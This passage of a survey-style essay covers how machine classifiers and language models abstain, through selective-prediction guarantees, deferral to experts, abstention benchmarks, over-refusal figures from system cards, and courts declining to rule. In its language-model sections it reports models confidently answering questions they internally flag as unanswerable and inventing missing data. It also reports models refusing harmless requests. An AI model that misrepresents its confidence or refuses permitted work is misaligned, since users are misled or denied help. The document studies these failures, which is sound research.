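where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of *n*. If *b* is below the target, the method lowers the cutoff to let in more cases, and otherwise it raises the cutoff. It narrows the range by half each time, so it needs only about a dozen attempts for 5,000 labelled cases. Each attempt gets an equal share of δ, because a designer who tries enough cutoffs will eventually find one that looks good by accident.

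Suppose the machine made no mistakes on 500 cases, the designer tried only one cutoff, and δ is 0.001. Then (1 − *b*)^500 = 0.001, which gives *b* = 1.4%. A perfect record on 500 cases is not enough to guarantee an error rate below 1% at that level of certainty. With a perfect record on 5,000 cases, the bound falls to 0.14%.

With the same δ and about 5,000 images for setting the cutoff, the CIFAR-10 network could be guaranteed to get at most 1% of its answers wrong. On about 5,000 new images, it answered 79% and got 0.92% of those wrong. The test error stayed under the calculated bound in every experiment Geifman and El-Yaniv report.

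Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a guarantee about the average. Their method has a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, and a loss that must never go up when λ does. The designer measures the average loss *R̂*(λ) on *n* labelled cases and takes the smallest λ for which

[*n*/(*n* + 1)] · *R̂*(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *B* is the largest possible loss on one case and α is the target. The second term treats the next case as though it will go as badly as it can. With a target of 10% and *B* = 1, the loss on 1,000 labelled cases has to be 9.91% or less, but on 50 cases it has to be 8.2% or less.

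They tested the method on images of growths in the gut, using a model that marks the pixels it classifies as growth. A more cautious setting marks more pixels. The target was to miss no more than 10% of each growth on average, and over 1,000 random divisions of the data the model missed an average of 9.87%. That average covers possible sets of labelled cases as well as patients. A hospital with an unlucky set could miss more than 10% on average for as long as it keeps the setting, whereas Geifman and El-Yaniv's method limits the chance of such an unlucky set to δ.

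Abstention breaks the condition that the loss must not rise as the machine becomes more cautious. Suppose a machine answers ten cases and gets one wrong, so its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, is 10%. If the designer raises the cutoff and the least confident answer drops out, but that answer was right, the machine is now wrong on one case in nine, or 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise in this way, their method may overshoot the target by almost any amount.

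A repair came four years later. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the guarantee really depends on stability, meaning how far the chosen cutoff moves when one case joins or leaves the labelled set. If it can move by *K* places in the ranking, the guaranteed accuracy falls short of the target 1 − α by at most

2 · max(α, 1 − α) · E[*K*] / (*n* + 1).

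*K* is small when the machine's errors are concentrated among its least confident answers. It can be large when the error rate stays close to the target throughout the confidence ranking, because many cutoffs then look about equally good. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 labelled images and a target of 90% accuracy, the estimated correction was 0.006, which raised accuracy from slightly below 90% to slightly above it. The estimate comes from resampling the labelled cases, and Angelopoulos does not prove that this always works.

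These guarantees all apply to averages over many cases, so a system with an overall error rate of 2% can have a much higher error rate for some group of patients.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule with a single figure for *A* treats the human as equally good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, drop that assumption. They give the system a classifier *h* and a rejector *r*, which decides who answers, and they charge it for whatever goes wrong under either:

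*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[cost of the classifier's answer, if *r*(*x*) = 0; cost of the expert's answer, if *r*(*x*) = 1].

When all mistakes are equally bad and consulting the expert adds no penalty, it is best to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case. If deferring instead carries a constant penalty, the formula reduces to Chow's.

With the earlier figures (100 for any mistake and 5 for handling), the machine should defer when the human's chance of being right is more than five percentage points higher than its own.

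| Case | Machine's chance of being right | Human's chance of being right | Cost if the machine answers | Cost if the human answers | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93% | 99% | 7 | 6 | Defer |
| Second | 85% | 95% | 15 | 10 | Defer |
| Third | 85% | 80% | 15 | 25 | Answer |

The machine hands over a case it would get right 93% of the time and keeps one it would get right 85% of the time, which it could not do with a single confidence cutoff.

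To train such a system, Mozannar and Sontag use cases that record both the right answer and the expert's decision. They add one extra output, "defer", to the classifier's list of labels. Training always raises the model's score for the right label, and it also raises the score for "defer" if the expert got the case right. The designer can reduce the weight on the label in cases the expert got right, so that training focuses on the expert's mistakes.

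Training the classifier and the rejector together can work better than training them separately. The simpler, separate method is to train an ordinary classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and let either the classifier or the expert answer, whichever is likely to be more reliable. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case where this method fails. The data contain a large group and a small one, and the expert is always right about the large one. The classifier can only separate the two possible answers with a straight line, which would work for the small group but not for the large one. Trained alone, the classifier is fitted to both groups at once and probably ends up with a line that suits neither. Trained with the rejector, it fits the small group and leaves the large one to the expert.

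This specialisation becomes a problem when the expert is away. In that example the classifier's line may be useless for the large group, so a manager who switches off deferral to get through a staff shortage would be relying on the model for the very cases it was never trained to handle. The training record can also go out of date if the experts whose decisions it contains leave or become more or less careful. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses changing experts, and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) addresses teams of experts.

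The system also has to estimate the human's chance of being right from the input *x* alone. This is difficult because, as Mozannar and Sontag allow, the expert may have information that the model lacks. A doctor who can talk to the patient may do well on a case that seems impossible to judge from the scan, but the model can learn this only if such cases share features visible in the scan.

### A test on hospital records

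*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) tested a simple cutoff on 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patient records. The task was to sort each stay into one of twelve care pathways, which an algorithm had extracted from the records. This sorting was a step towards prior authorisation, a payer's approval of treatment before it happens. Stays above the cutoff would proceed automatically, and a clinician would review the rest.

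| Confidence score | Number of stays | Share sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.30 | 5,561 | 23% |
| 0.30 to 0.47 | 2,913 | 36% |
| 0.47 to 0.65 | 869 | 65% |
| 0.65 to 0.82 | 424 | 86% |
| 0.82 to 1.00 | 233 | 94% |

The score ranks the stays well, since accuracy rises with each band. But the model is right about only 35% of stays overall, so few remain once the low-scoring bands are excluded. With the cutoff at 0.8, it handles 3% of stays and gets 93% of them right. Doku suggests that an organisation with 100,000 cases a month could process 3,000 of them automatically at that setting. About 210 of those would be assigned to the wrong pathway.

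The table also shows how a cost rule differs from a target for the error rate. With the human reviewer described earlier, abstaining costs 13, which gives a threshold of 0.87. The top band meets that threshold. The band below, at 86%, narrowly misses it, since a machine answer there costs 13.9 on average. Yet a designer who only wanted 87% accuracy overall could have the machine answer in both bands, because the top band's high accuracy raises their average to 89%, even though a human should answer the cases in the lower band.

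Doku's test had no human reviewers, so nobody knows what *A* really was, or whether human reviewers would have done better on the 97% of stays that would have reached them. The Dutch screening study is stronger evidence on this point because it tested the machine and the radiologists together.

### Algorithmic resignation

An organisation may want to keep a machine out of some decisions even when its confidence is high. Bhatt and Sargeant (2024), in *When Should Algorithms Resign?*, use the term "algorithmic resignation" for an organisation deliberately limiting AI assistance in favour of unaided human decisions. In their account, the organisation builds the limit into the software so that it does not depend on staff remembering a policy.

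One reason they consider is the model's uncertainty, which existing methods of abstention can handle. Another is who the user is. A hospital might show a model's predictions to junior doctors and not to senior ones, or it might press experienced doctors to look at them as a check on overconfidence. Rules and professional norms can also be reasons. A law firm might let its staff use a chatbot for internal research but not in dealings with clients. The selection function now depends on the user and the purpose as well as on *x*. If radiologists reviewed even the AI's confident recalls, as Verboom suggests, that would be a resignation of this kind.

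Resignation can go further than deferral in hiding the machine's output from the person who decides. This conflicts with the advice that an expert who won't give a verdict should still report the probability. Bhatt and Sargeant think that showing people uncertain predictions would probably make their decisions worse, and they cite research in which people who relied too heavily on an AI system did worse than either the person or the system alone. A hospital can test whether a 60% score helps or misleads radiologists by having some read the same scans with the score and some without it. Bhatt and Sargeant's paper is a proposal and reports no such trial.

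Bhatt and Sargeant also discuss milder measures than abstention. For example, a content moderation tool could display a high-uncertainty warning and recommend a manual review, and the moderator could ignore the warning. They count such a disclaimer as a form of resignation too, so the term covers more than abstention.

They argue for resignation largely by citing benefits to the organisation, including lower costs, a better reputation and easier compliance with the law. They acknowledge that parties want different amounts of AI. A hospital may like a tool for its efficiency while an insurer worries about overuse. Whoever sets the rule in effect chooses *A* and *L*, and the method doesn't require them to use the patient's costs rather than their own.

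### When confidence scores fail

Every design that relies on a cutoff assumes that the machine is more accurate on the cases it answers than on those it declines. Doku proves that raising the cutoff never lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of scores where the machine is more accurate than it is on everything above the band. The accuracy above a low cutoff is a weighted average of the accuracy above a higher cutoff and the accuracy in the band between them, so discarding the band lowers the average if the band is the more accurate of the two. Doku concedes that this condition amounts to requiring that "confidence means what it should", and considers explaining when the condition fails more important than the theorem.

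Sometimes the score is badly made. Doku first used hand-picked weights to score browsing sessions in an online advertising dataset. Sessions with low scores led to a sale 9.3% of the time, but those with middling scores did so only 6.9% of the time. When a standard statistical model fitted to the same information produced the scores, the sale rate rose with the score, from 4.8% for low scores to 7.6% for middling scores and 14.5% for the highest.

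Other failures come from changes in the world. Doku trained a model to predict how people would rate films, using the MovieLens collection of 100,000 ratings, and based its confidence on how many ratings were available. One test used new users, so the model lacked data on them. Another trained the model on earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, when tastes might have changed. The table gives the typical error, in stars, on the predictions that remain after the model withholds its least confident ones.

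| Share withheld | New users, confidence from counts | Later ratings, confidence from counts | Later ratings, confidence from agreement among five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

With new users, abstaining reduces the model's errors on the remaining predictions at every level of abstention. With later ratings, it helps a little at first and then makes the errors larger. A model that withholds a quarter of its predictions makes larger errors on the rest than a model that answers everything. A count of past ratings measures how much data the model has about a user's old tastes, but not whether those tastes have changed.

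Doku tried resetting the cutoffs regularly on recent data, but this did slightly worse than leaving them alone, with an average error of 1.032 against 1.028 when the model withheld 15%. A new cutoff can't help if the score ranks the cases in the wrong order. Doku got better results by training five versions of the model from different random starting points and using their disagreement as the uncertainty score. The last column of the table shows these results. A score based only on how recent the ratings were also did better than the counts, but adding the counts back in made it worse.

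The differences in these tests are small, mostly a few hundredths of a star, and the evidence that abstention backfires under drift comes mainly from this one collection of film ratings. These results are not a reliable guide to the size of the effect in a hospital, but the mechanism is more general. After a scanner is replaced or a new strain of a disease appears, a medical model could be highly confident because it has plenty of old data, and still be wrong.

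Some designers train a separate model to detect the exceptional cases, on which the main model is likely to be badly wrong. In Doku's film data, this detector had learned what was unusual in the past, and its AUC fell from 0.71 on the training data to 0.62 on later ratings (0.5 is chance). The share of predictions that counted as badly wrong rose from 5% to 14% between the two sets.

In *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Rabanser (2025) asks how far a real system falls short of one that ranks its answers perfectly by confidence. A perfect ranking would put every wrong answer below every right one. With that ranking, the CIFAR-10 network, which was 93.5% accurate, could have answered about 94% of images with errors on only 1% of them. Under Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, it answered 79%.

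Rabanser divides such a gap into five parts, which have different remedies. Some cases are ambiguous even for an ideal model, and having several people label each one reduces the noise they cause. The model may be too simple for the task, in which case a larger one helps. The confidence score may rank the cases badly. The labelled set used for checking may be too small. The fifth part covers everything else, including faulty training and changes in the data after deployment.

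Engineers often respond to overconfident scores by recalibrating them, so that answers with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Rabanser proves that recalibration can't repair a bad ranking if it keeps the scores in the same order, because the machine would still abstain on the same cases at any given coverage. Recalibration is still worth doing for a designer who uses Chow's rule, which needs true probabilities.

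Engineers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training, and Rabanser's own method for improving the ranking compares those copies' answers. If the copies kept changing their answer to a case until late in training, the finished model is more likely to be wrong about that case and should abstain. This gives some of the benefit of comparing several models, as Doku did, but requires training only one. The method assumes that the operator wants the scores to be accurate, and Rabanser shows elsewhere in the thesis that an operator can fake uncertainty to turn chosen people away.

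The statistical guarantees don't cover changes in the data. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues make a slightly weaker assumption, that the labelled cases and the next one were equally likely to have arrived in any order. Extensions allow for some kinds of change. But if the scores no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones, the error rate is much the same at every cutoff, and a system required to meet its target error rate may be left answering almost nothing.

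Doku recommends sorting held-out cases into bands by confidence before deployment and checking that accuracy rises from each band to the next. To catch drift, those cases should come from a later period than the training data. The check also needs repeating once the system is in use, and abstention makes that harder. A radiologist reads each scan that the machine passes on, so the hospital soon learns how well the machine would have read it. Nobody reads the scans that the machine confidently reports as normal, so a missed cancer may go undetected for years. To measure the machine's selective risk, the hospital also has to send radiologists a random sample of the scans it answered confidently, and pay for some of the readings that the machine was supposed to make unnecessary.

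## Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model builds its answer from fragments of text and, like the program that writes captions, has no fixed list of answers to divide the probability among. The probability it gives each fragment depends on wording as well as truth. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The French capital is Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability among them, and a false answer can get a higher probability than a true one if it is worded more fluently.

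A model may also need to abstain because of a problem with the question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram. The owner asks how much to give her, but doesn't mention her weight. However much a model knows about prednisone, it can't work out the dose without the weight, so it should ask what the dog weighs. Other questions have no known answer, have an answer that has changed since the model was trained, or rest on a false premise. Friedman's example of a false premise is a question about the colour of Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari. Jefferson never had one, so "red" is wrong however confident the model is in it.

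### Signals of confidence

The easiest way to gauge a model's confidence is to ask the model. An engineer can request a percentage along with the answer, or show the model its own answer and ask whether it is true. Kirichenko and colleagues cite several studies that found these self-reports to be a limited guide to the model's real uncertainty, especially on new kinds of question.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, so the disagreement would have shown that it was guessing. They also asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten attempts it answered only 2 or 3, though the correct answer is 1. This method is therefore better at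 catching answers a model makes up afresh each time than mistakes it makes consistently.

A popular version of this method, called semantic entropy, groups the answers by meaning before measuring how widely they vary, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. It requires generating several answers to every question and comparing them.

Researchers can also use the model's activations, the numbers inside the network while it produces an answer. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether an answer was marked right or wrong. Running the probe adds very little computation to each answer. But someone has to mark the training answers and fit a new probe when the model changes. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial chatbot usually lack.

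In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared these signals on three sets of factual questions, using three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Of the answers they withheld because the text had a low probability, 59% were wrong, compared with 85% of those withheld using semantic entropy. They then trained the models further for accuracy, which often weakened the signals other than the probe in Llama-3.1-8B. The probe, fitted after that training, held up better and was the most consistent signal overall, although semantic entropy beat it for one model on two of the question sets.

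A confidence score can also come from evidence outside the model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) describes a system that splits a scientific claim into conditions and uses a second model to check each one against sentences from the literature. The score depends on how far support outweighs contradiction, or the reverse. Across six language models, accuracy varied only modestly, while withholding the low-confidence answers cut errors substantially when the system still answered a moderate share of the questions. But the score uses only the most clear-cut of the critical conditions, so on the paper's medical questions the system can give a confident "yes" when it has strong evidence for one condition and none for another.

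### Why tests reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, a team of four that includes three OpenAI employees, first explain why models invent facts. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if someone's birthday appears only once in the training text, a model can't infer it from the rest of the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training.

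Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't, because developers want their models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to score responses from 1 to 10, and its marking guide suggests that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains falsehoods.

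On a test like this, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, and "I don't know" scores 0. Even a wild guess at a birthday is worth making. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold *t*, stating it in the instructions, and taking away *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

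This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. Multiplying out gives *p* − *pt* > *t* − *pt*, so answering pays only when *p* > *t*. (This is Chow's rule with points instead of costs.)

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives a penalty of 2 when *t* is two-thirds.

| Model's chance of being right | Expected score if errors cost nothing | Expected score if errors cost 3 |
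|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |

Kalai and colleagues want to build these penalties into the main benchmarks, because they think a few extra tests for hallucination would not help much if every other test still rewarded guessing. They also want the threshold stated so that models can adjust to it. If it is hidden, a bold model does better when the penalty is low and a cautious one does better when it is high, so no model is best in general. With stated thresholds, an examiner can ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model becomes more careful as the penalty rises.

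The argument proves which strategy is best for a test-taker who knows the rules, but experiments are needed to show whether training produces that strategy.

### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta ran the largest of these experiments. They reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstaining was sometimes the right response. They made three more from maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. The benchmark has 20 datasets and over 35,000 unanswerable questions, mixed with answerable ones. They tested 20 models on it, all from 2024 or early 2025.

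The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the tested model abstained. A small language model judged whether each response counted as an abstention, and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had checked. The definition of abstention was generous, since a response could count if it only expressed uncertainty or added a caveat.

Even so, recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Making the model bigger hardly helped. Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had about the same average recall. The models rarely abstained on questions that had an answer, so their mistakes were mostly answering when they should have abstained.

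Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, with the ordinary models they were built from. Surprisingly, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even in maths and science, where reasoning training helps most. On one maths problem with a missing figure, a reasoning model invented the figure and solved the problem. When one of the models was allowed to reason for longer, it got more of the answerable questions right, but its abstention stayed flat on one dataset and got worse on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

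The written-out reasoning often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem can be solved but fail to say so when it can't. This suggests that the models can detect at least some unanswerable questions but have learned in training to answer them anyway.

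Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence of that in Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved as the models learned from example responses and then from people's preferences between responses. It got worse in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. Kalai and colleagues would predict this decline, but their explanation is still a hypothesis, and the stage-by-stage evidence comes from one model family.

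Operators can partly change when a model abstains without retraining it. Adding instructions that describe when to abstain led both ordinary and reasoning models to abstain in more of the cases where they should, with little increase in needless abstentions. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying problem.

None of these models is current, so the 24% figure may not hold for the models of late 2026. The judge's errors also make small differences between models unreliable. Those errors matter less for the reasoning result, unless the judge was especially inaccurate on reasoning models' responses.

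### Does training a model to abstain work?

Developers who reward models for answering could reward them for abstaining instead. TruthRL, a training method that Zhang and colleagues use as their main example, gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. Developers could also let the model answer everything, without retraining it, and withhold the answers with low confidence scores.

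Since a model can keep its error rate low just by answering few questions, Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches at the same coverage *c*. They then split the error rate among the answers into parts:

*r*(*c*) = *r*₀/*c* − *G*_ans − [(1 − *c*)/*c*] · *G*_dis

Here *r*₀ is the original model's error rate when it answers everything. *G*_dis is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong, so it measures how well the method chooses which questions to withhold. *G*_ans is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered.

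Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. A filter withholds 50 answers, of which 35 were wrong, so *G*_dis is 35/50 = 0.7. That leaves 5 errors in 50 answers, or 10%, which matches the formula: 0.4/0.5 − 0 − 0.7 = 0.1. Another method withholds answers to the same 50 questions, but its training also corrected two of the remaining errors, so *G*_ans is 2/50 = 0.04 and the error rate falls to 6%. Because both methods abstain on the same questions, the second method's lower error rate comes entirely from better answers and is not evidence of better abstention.

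Zhang and colleagues found roughly this in October 2026. Averaged over three models and three sets of questions, 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined to answer were ones the original model would have got wrong. For semantic entropy, applied to the original model without any training, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL still had fewer errors among its answers, because its average *G*_ans was about 5%, while a filter that leaves the answers unchanged has a *G*_ans of zero.

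They then trained the models for accuracy alone and filtered the answers afterwards with a probe. When each method answered the same share of questions as the standard version of TruthRL, the average error rates were 31.3% for the original models with semantic entropy, 26.9% for TruthRL, and 26.0% for accuracy training with the probe. Accuracy training with the probe did better in 17 of 27 comparisons with different versions of TruthRL, but its average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, and it did slightly worse on the other two. Training a model to abstain may therefore add little beyond what better answers and a good filter provide, though the experiment covers only small models and short factual questions answered from memory.

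The accuracy training gave −1 for anything except a right answer, so it penalized "I don't know" as much as an error. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for hallucination. The resulting model guesses freely, and the filter catches many of the guesses. A model that is bad at abstaining by itself can therefore be part of a system that abstains well, as long as whoever deploys it keeps the filter on.

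Zhang and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that better scoring would be enough. They trained versions of TruthRL with rewards of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 points for abstaining. A model that followed these incentives perfectly would answer when its chance of being right was above 75%, 50% and 25% respectively, so the share of questions it answered should rise as the reward falls. On one set of trivia questions, the versions based on Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7%, 72.7% and 73.9%. In eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset, the share answered varied by less than five percentage points, though this may not hold for other training methods.

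### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2026

One widely used test, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise errors. It has 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in law, health, software and other fields, written with an automated system that drew on authoritative sources. The model being tested has no search tool. Its instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. It gains a point for a right answer, loses one for a wrong answer, and scores nothing for an abstention or a partly right answer. The net score is the total points as a percentage of the number of questions.

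When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, which is what a model would score by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

Scores have since risen a lot. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, with a score of 54, even though Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The shares of wrong answers in the table below are estimates based on each model's published net score, accuracy or hallucination rate. The two versions have different questions, so a gain between them is not an exact measure of progress.

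| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2026 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.1 knows more than Gemini 4 Carbon, on this evidence, but also guesses much more. If errors cost nothing, Fable wins by 68 to 59. If an error costs 3 points, as it would with a threshold of 75%, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2. Somebody who can check every answer might reasonably choose Fable, and somebody who can't should choose Carbon. Fable might also guess less if its instructions stated the higher penalty, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, but this test doesn't state one. (The leaderboard lists the Claude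 entry with "Default Fallback", so a second model may have supplied some of the answers.)

The test's hallucination rate is easy to misread because it counts wrong answers as a share of only the questions the model did not get right. Fable's rate is about 69%, although only 22% of its responses are wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but it is not among the top three for net score. Its accuracy therefore can't be much above 48%, and it must have left about half of the questions unanswered or only partly answered.

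Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, has also partly adopted the advice about mainstream benchmarks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now gives accuracy on the test a 10% weight in the company's general index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination another 5%.

Developers report similar measures in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's testing. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on Anthropic's own set of difficult questions. Mythos answered 60.1% correctly and expressed uncertainty about 12.9%, so it got about 27% wrong. It expressed uncertainty about roughly a third of the questions it did not answer correctly. In a separate test reported in the card for Opus 4.7, the model pushed back on false premises 77.2% of the time and went along with them in nearly a quarter of cases,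 according to the news article *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026).

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also abstain too much. Most of the concern is about over-refusal, where a model declines a harmless request because it resembles a dangerous one. For example, a chemistry teacher asking about toxic gases might get no answer. Developers measure over-refusal by writing harmless requests on sensitive subjects and counting how many the model declines.

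Evaluators who measure over-refusal also have to test requests that really do break the rules, because a model that answered everything would never refuse a harmless request. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports results for the two kinds of request separately. On the rule-breaking requests, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly 98.76% of the time, up from 97.27% for Opus 4.

Measured rates of over-refusal are low. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card, Alignment and Safety*, a review of Anthropic's figures for its late-2025 model, gives 0.23% for Opus 4.5, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Opus 4.1. The refusals mainly involved requests related to chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Reasoning at length made Opus 4.5 refuse slightly more often, whereas reasoning made the models in AbstentionBench abstain less. These results come from different models, but they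 suggest that declining out of caution and admitting ignorance are separate behaviors, and that a developer can't measure one by testing the other.

Later models have not all moved in the same direction. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes the model's over-refusal as among the lowest of any recent model. In the June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports tests of cybersecurity requests in its coding tool. The model refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

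A separate filter may block a request that the model would have answered, so the model's own refusals are only part of what users experience. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for its cybersecurity filters, which will still block some harmless or borderline uses. A test of the model without its filters would not count these blocks.

Even if a model rarely refuses harmless requests, many of its refusals can be mistakes. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests and handled 99.78% of rule-breaking ones safely. Suppose it receives 100,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 1% of them break the rules, and every safe response to those is a refusal. It then correctly refuses about 998 requests and wrongly refuses about 228, so roughly one refusal in five is a mistake. If only 0.1% of the requests break the rules, it correctly refuses about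 100 and wrongly refuses about 230, so most of its refusals are mistakes. The test results are the same in both cases. To tell which is closer to the truth, the company would need to know how common rule-breaking requests are in real use.

### From benchmarks to real use

Tests of uncertainty have the same problem. The proportion of unanswerable questions in AbstentionBench was a design choice, and it doesn't match the proportion real users ask. A model that fails on questions with missing details will cause far more trouble in a clinic, where patients routinely leave things out, than in a trivia app.

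How often a model abstains also depends on its instructions. The AA-Omniscience prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, which few people tell a chatbot. Kirichenko and colleagues found that instructions to abstain can raise recall considerably, so a model may guess more in ordinary use than its score on such a test suggests. AA-Omniscience also gives a blocked answer the same zero as "I don't know", so its scores don't distinguish a model that lacks knowledge from one that withholds it.

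The tests may be too harsh in other respects, because they mostly require models to answer from memory, while many products search the web. The article on Opus 4.7 also cites OpenAI's figures for its own models, which gave some incorrect information in up to 10.9% of responses without browsing and up to 5.8% with it. Kalai and colleagues point out that searching does not remove the incentive to guess, because a search can fail and the model still has to decide whether to answer.

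Most of these test questions have one short answer, while people often ask for a biography, a legal letter or a plan. A biography may contain forty true statements and one invented date. The model should leave out the date and write the rest, but a test that marks the whole response as right, wrong or abstaining cannot reward that. Sometimes even the full conversation doesn't show whether a response was right. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles.

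The tests also stop when the model responds. AbstentionBench gives a model credit for asking what the dog weighs, but it does not record whether the owner then weighs the dog, gives up, or gets a dose from another chatbot that doesn't ask.

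## How do institutions justify declining to decide?

A benchmark can stop once the model has responded, but when a court or an auditor declines to decide, someone is left with an unsettled dispute or unchecked accounts. Such institutions have therefore written rules about when they may abstain and what they must state when they do. These rules differ widely. A French judge who refuses to rule because the law is unclear can be prosecuted, while an English auditor who can't get enough evidence must withhold an opinion.

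### Courts

Article 4 of the French Civil Code, unchanged since 1804, exposes a judge to prosecution for denial of justice if he declines to rule on the grounds that the law has a gap or is unclear. The French textbook *Les institutions judiciaires* gives the penalty as a €7,500 fine and a ban from public office for 5 to 20 years. The penalty applies only if the judge persists after a warning or order from a superior, and the textbook notes that it is hard to identify that superior.

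A judge can obey Article 4 however weak the evidence is, because the burden of proof determines who loses when a point stays unproven. If a lender can't show that she lent the money, the judge rejects her claim. If the prosecution can't prove guilt, the court acquits. The judge may still be unsure whether the loan took place, but he has ruled on the claim, so the lender can appeal, which she couldn't do if the court had never taken up her case.

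The burden of proof does not help a judge when the law itself has a gap. The judge must then reason from related rules or general principles, and Article 5 of the Code forbids him to turn the result into a general rule.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, has more freedom when it gives advice. A UN body can ask it a legal question even when no claimant is waiting for a ruling. The headnote to *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) indicates that the Court has discretion over whether to give an opinion and considers whether there are compelling reasons to decline. On the day it issued that opinion, the Court declined to answer a similar question from the World Health Organization because the legality of nuclear weapons lay outside that agency's work. The Court abstained for lack of authority and gave the WHO no answer on the law.

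The UN General Assembly had asked much the same question, and the International Court of Justice answered that request in part. It held that using nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. But it wrote that it "cannot conclude definitively" whether their use would be lawful in "an extreme circumstance of self-defence", where a state's survival is at stake. It based this on the current state of international law and the facts available to it.

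Judge Rosalyn Higgins dissented. She thought the Court had in effect declared that the law had no answer, when a judge's job is to work out which of two competing rules should prevail and explain why. French law would have required a judge facing a similar conflict to choose between the rules.

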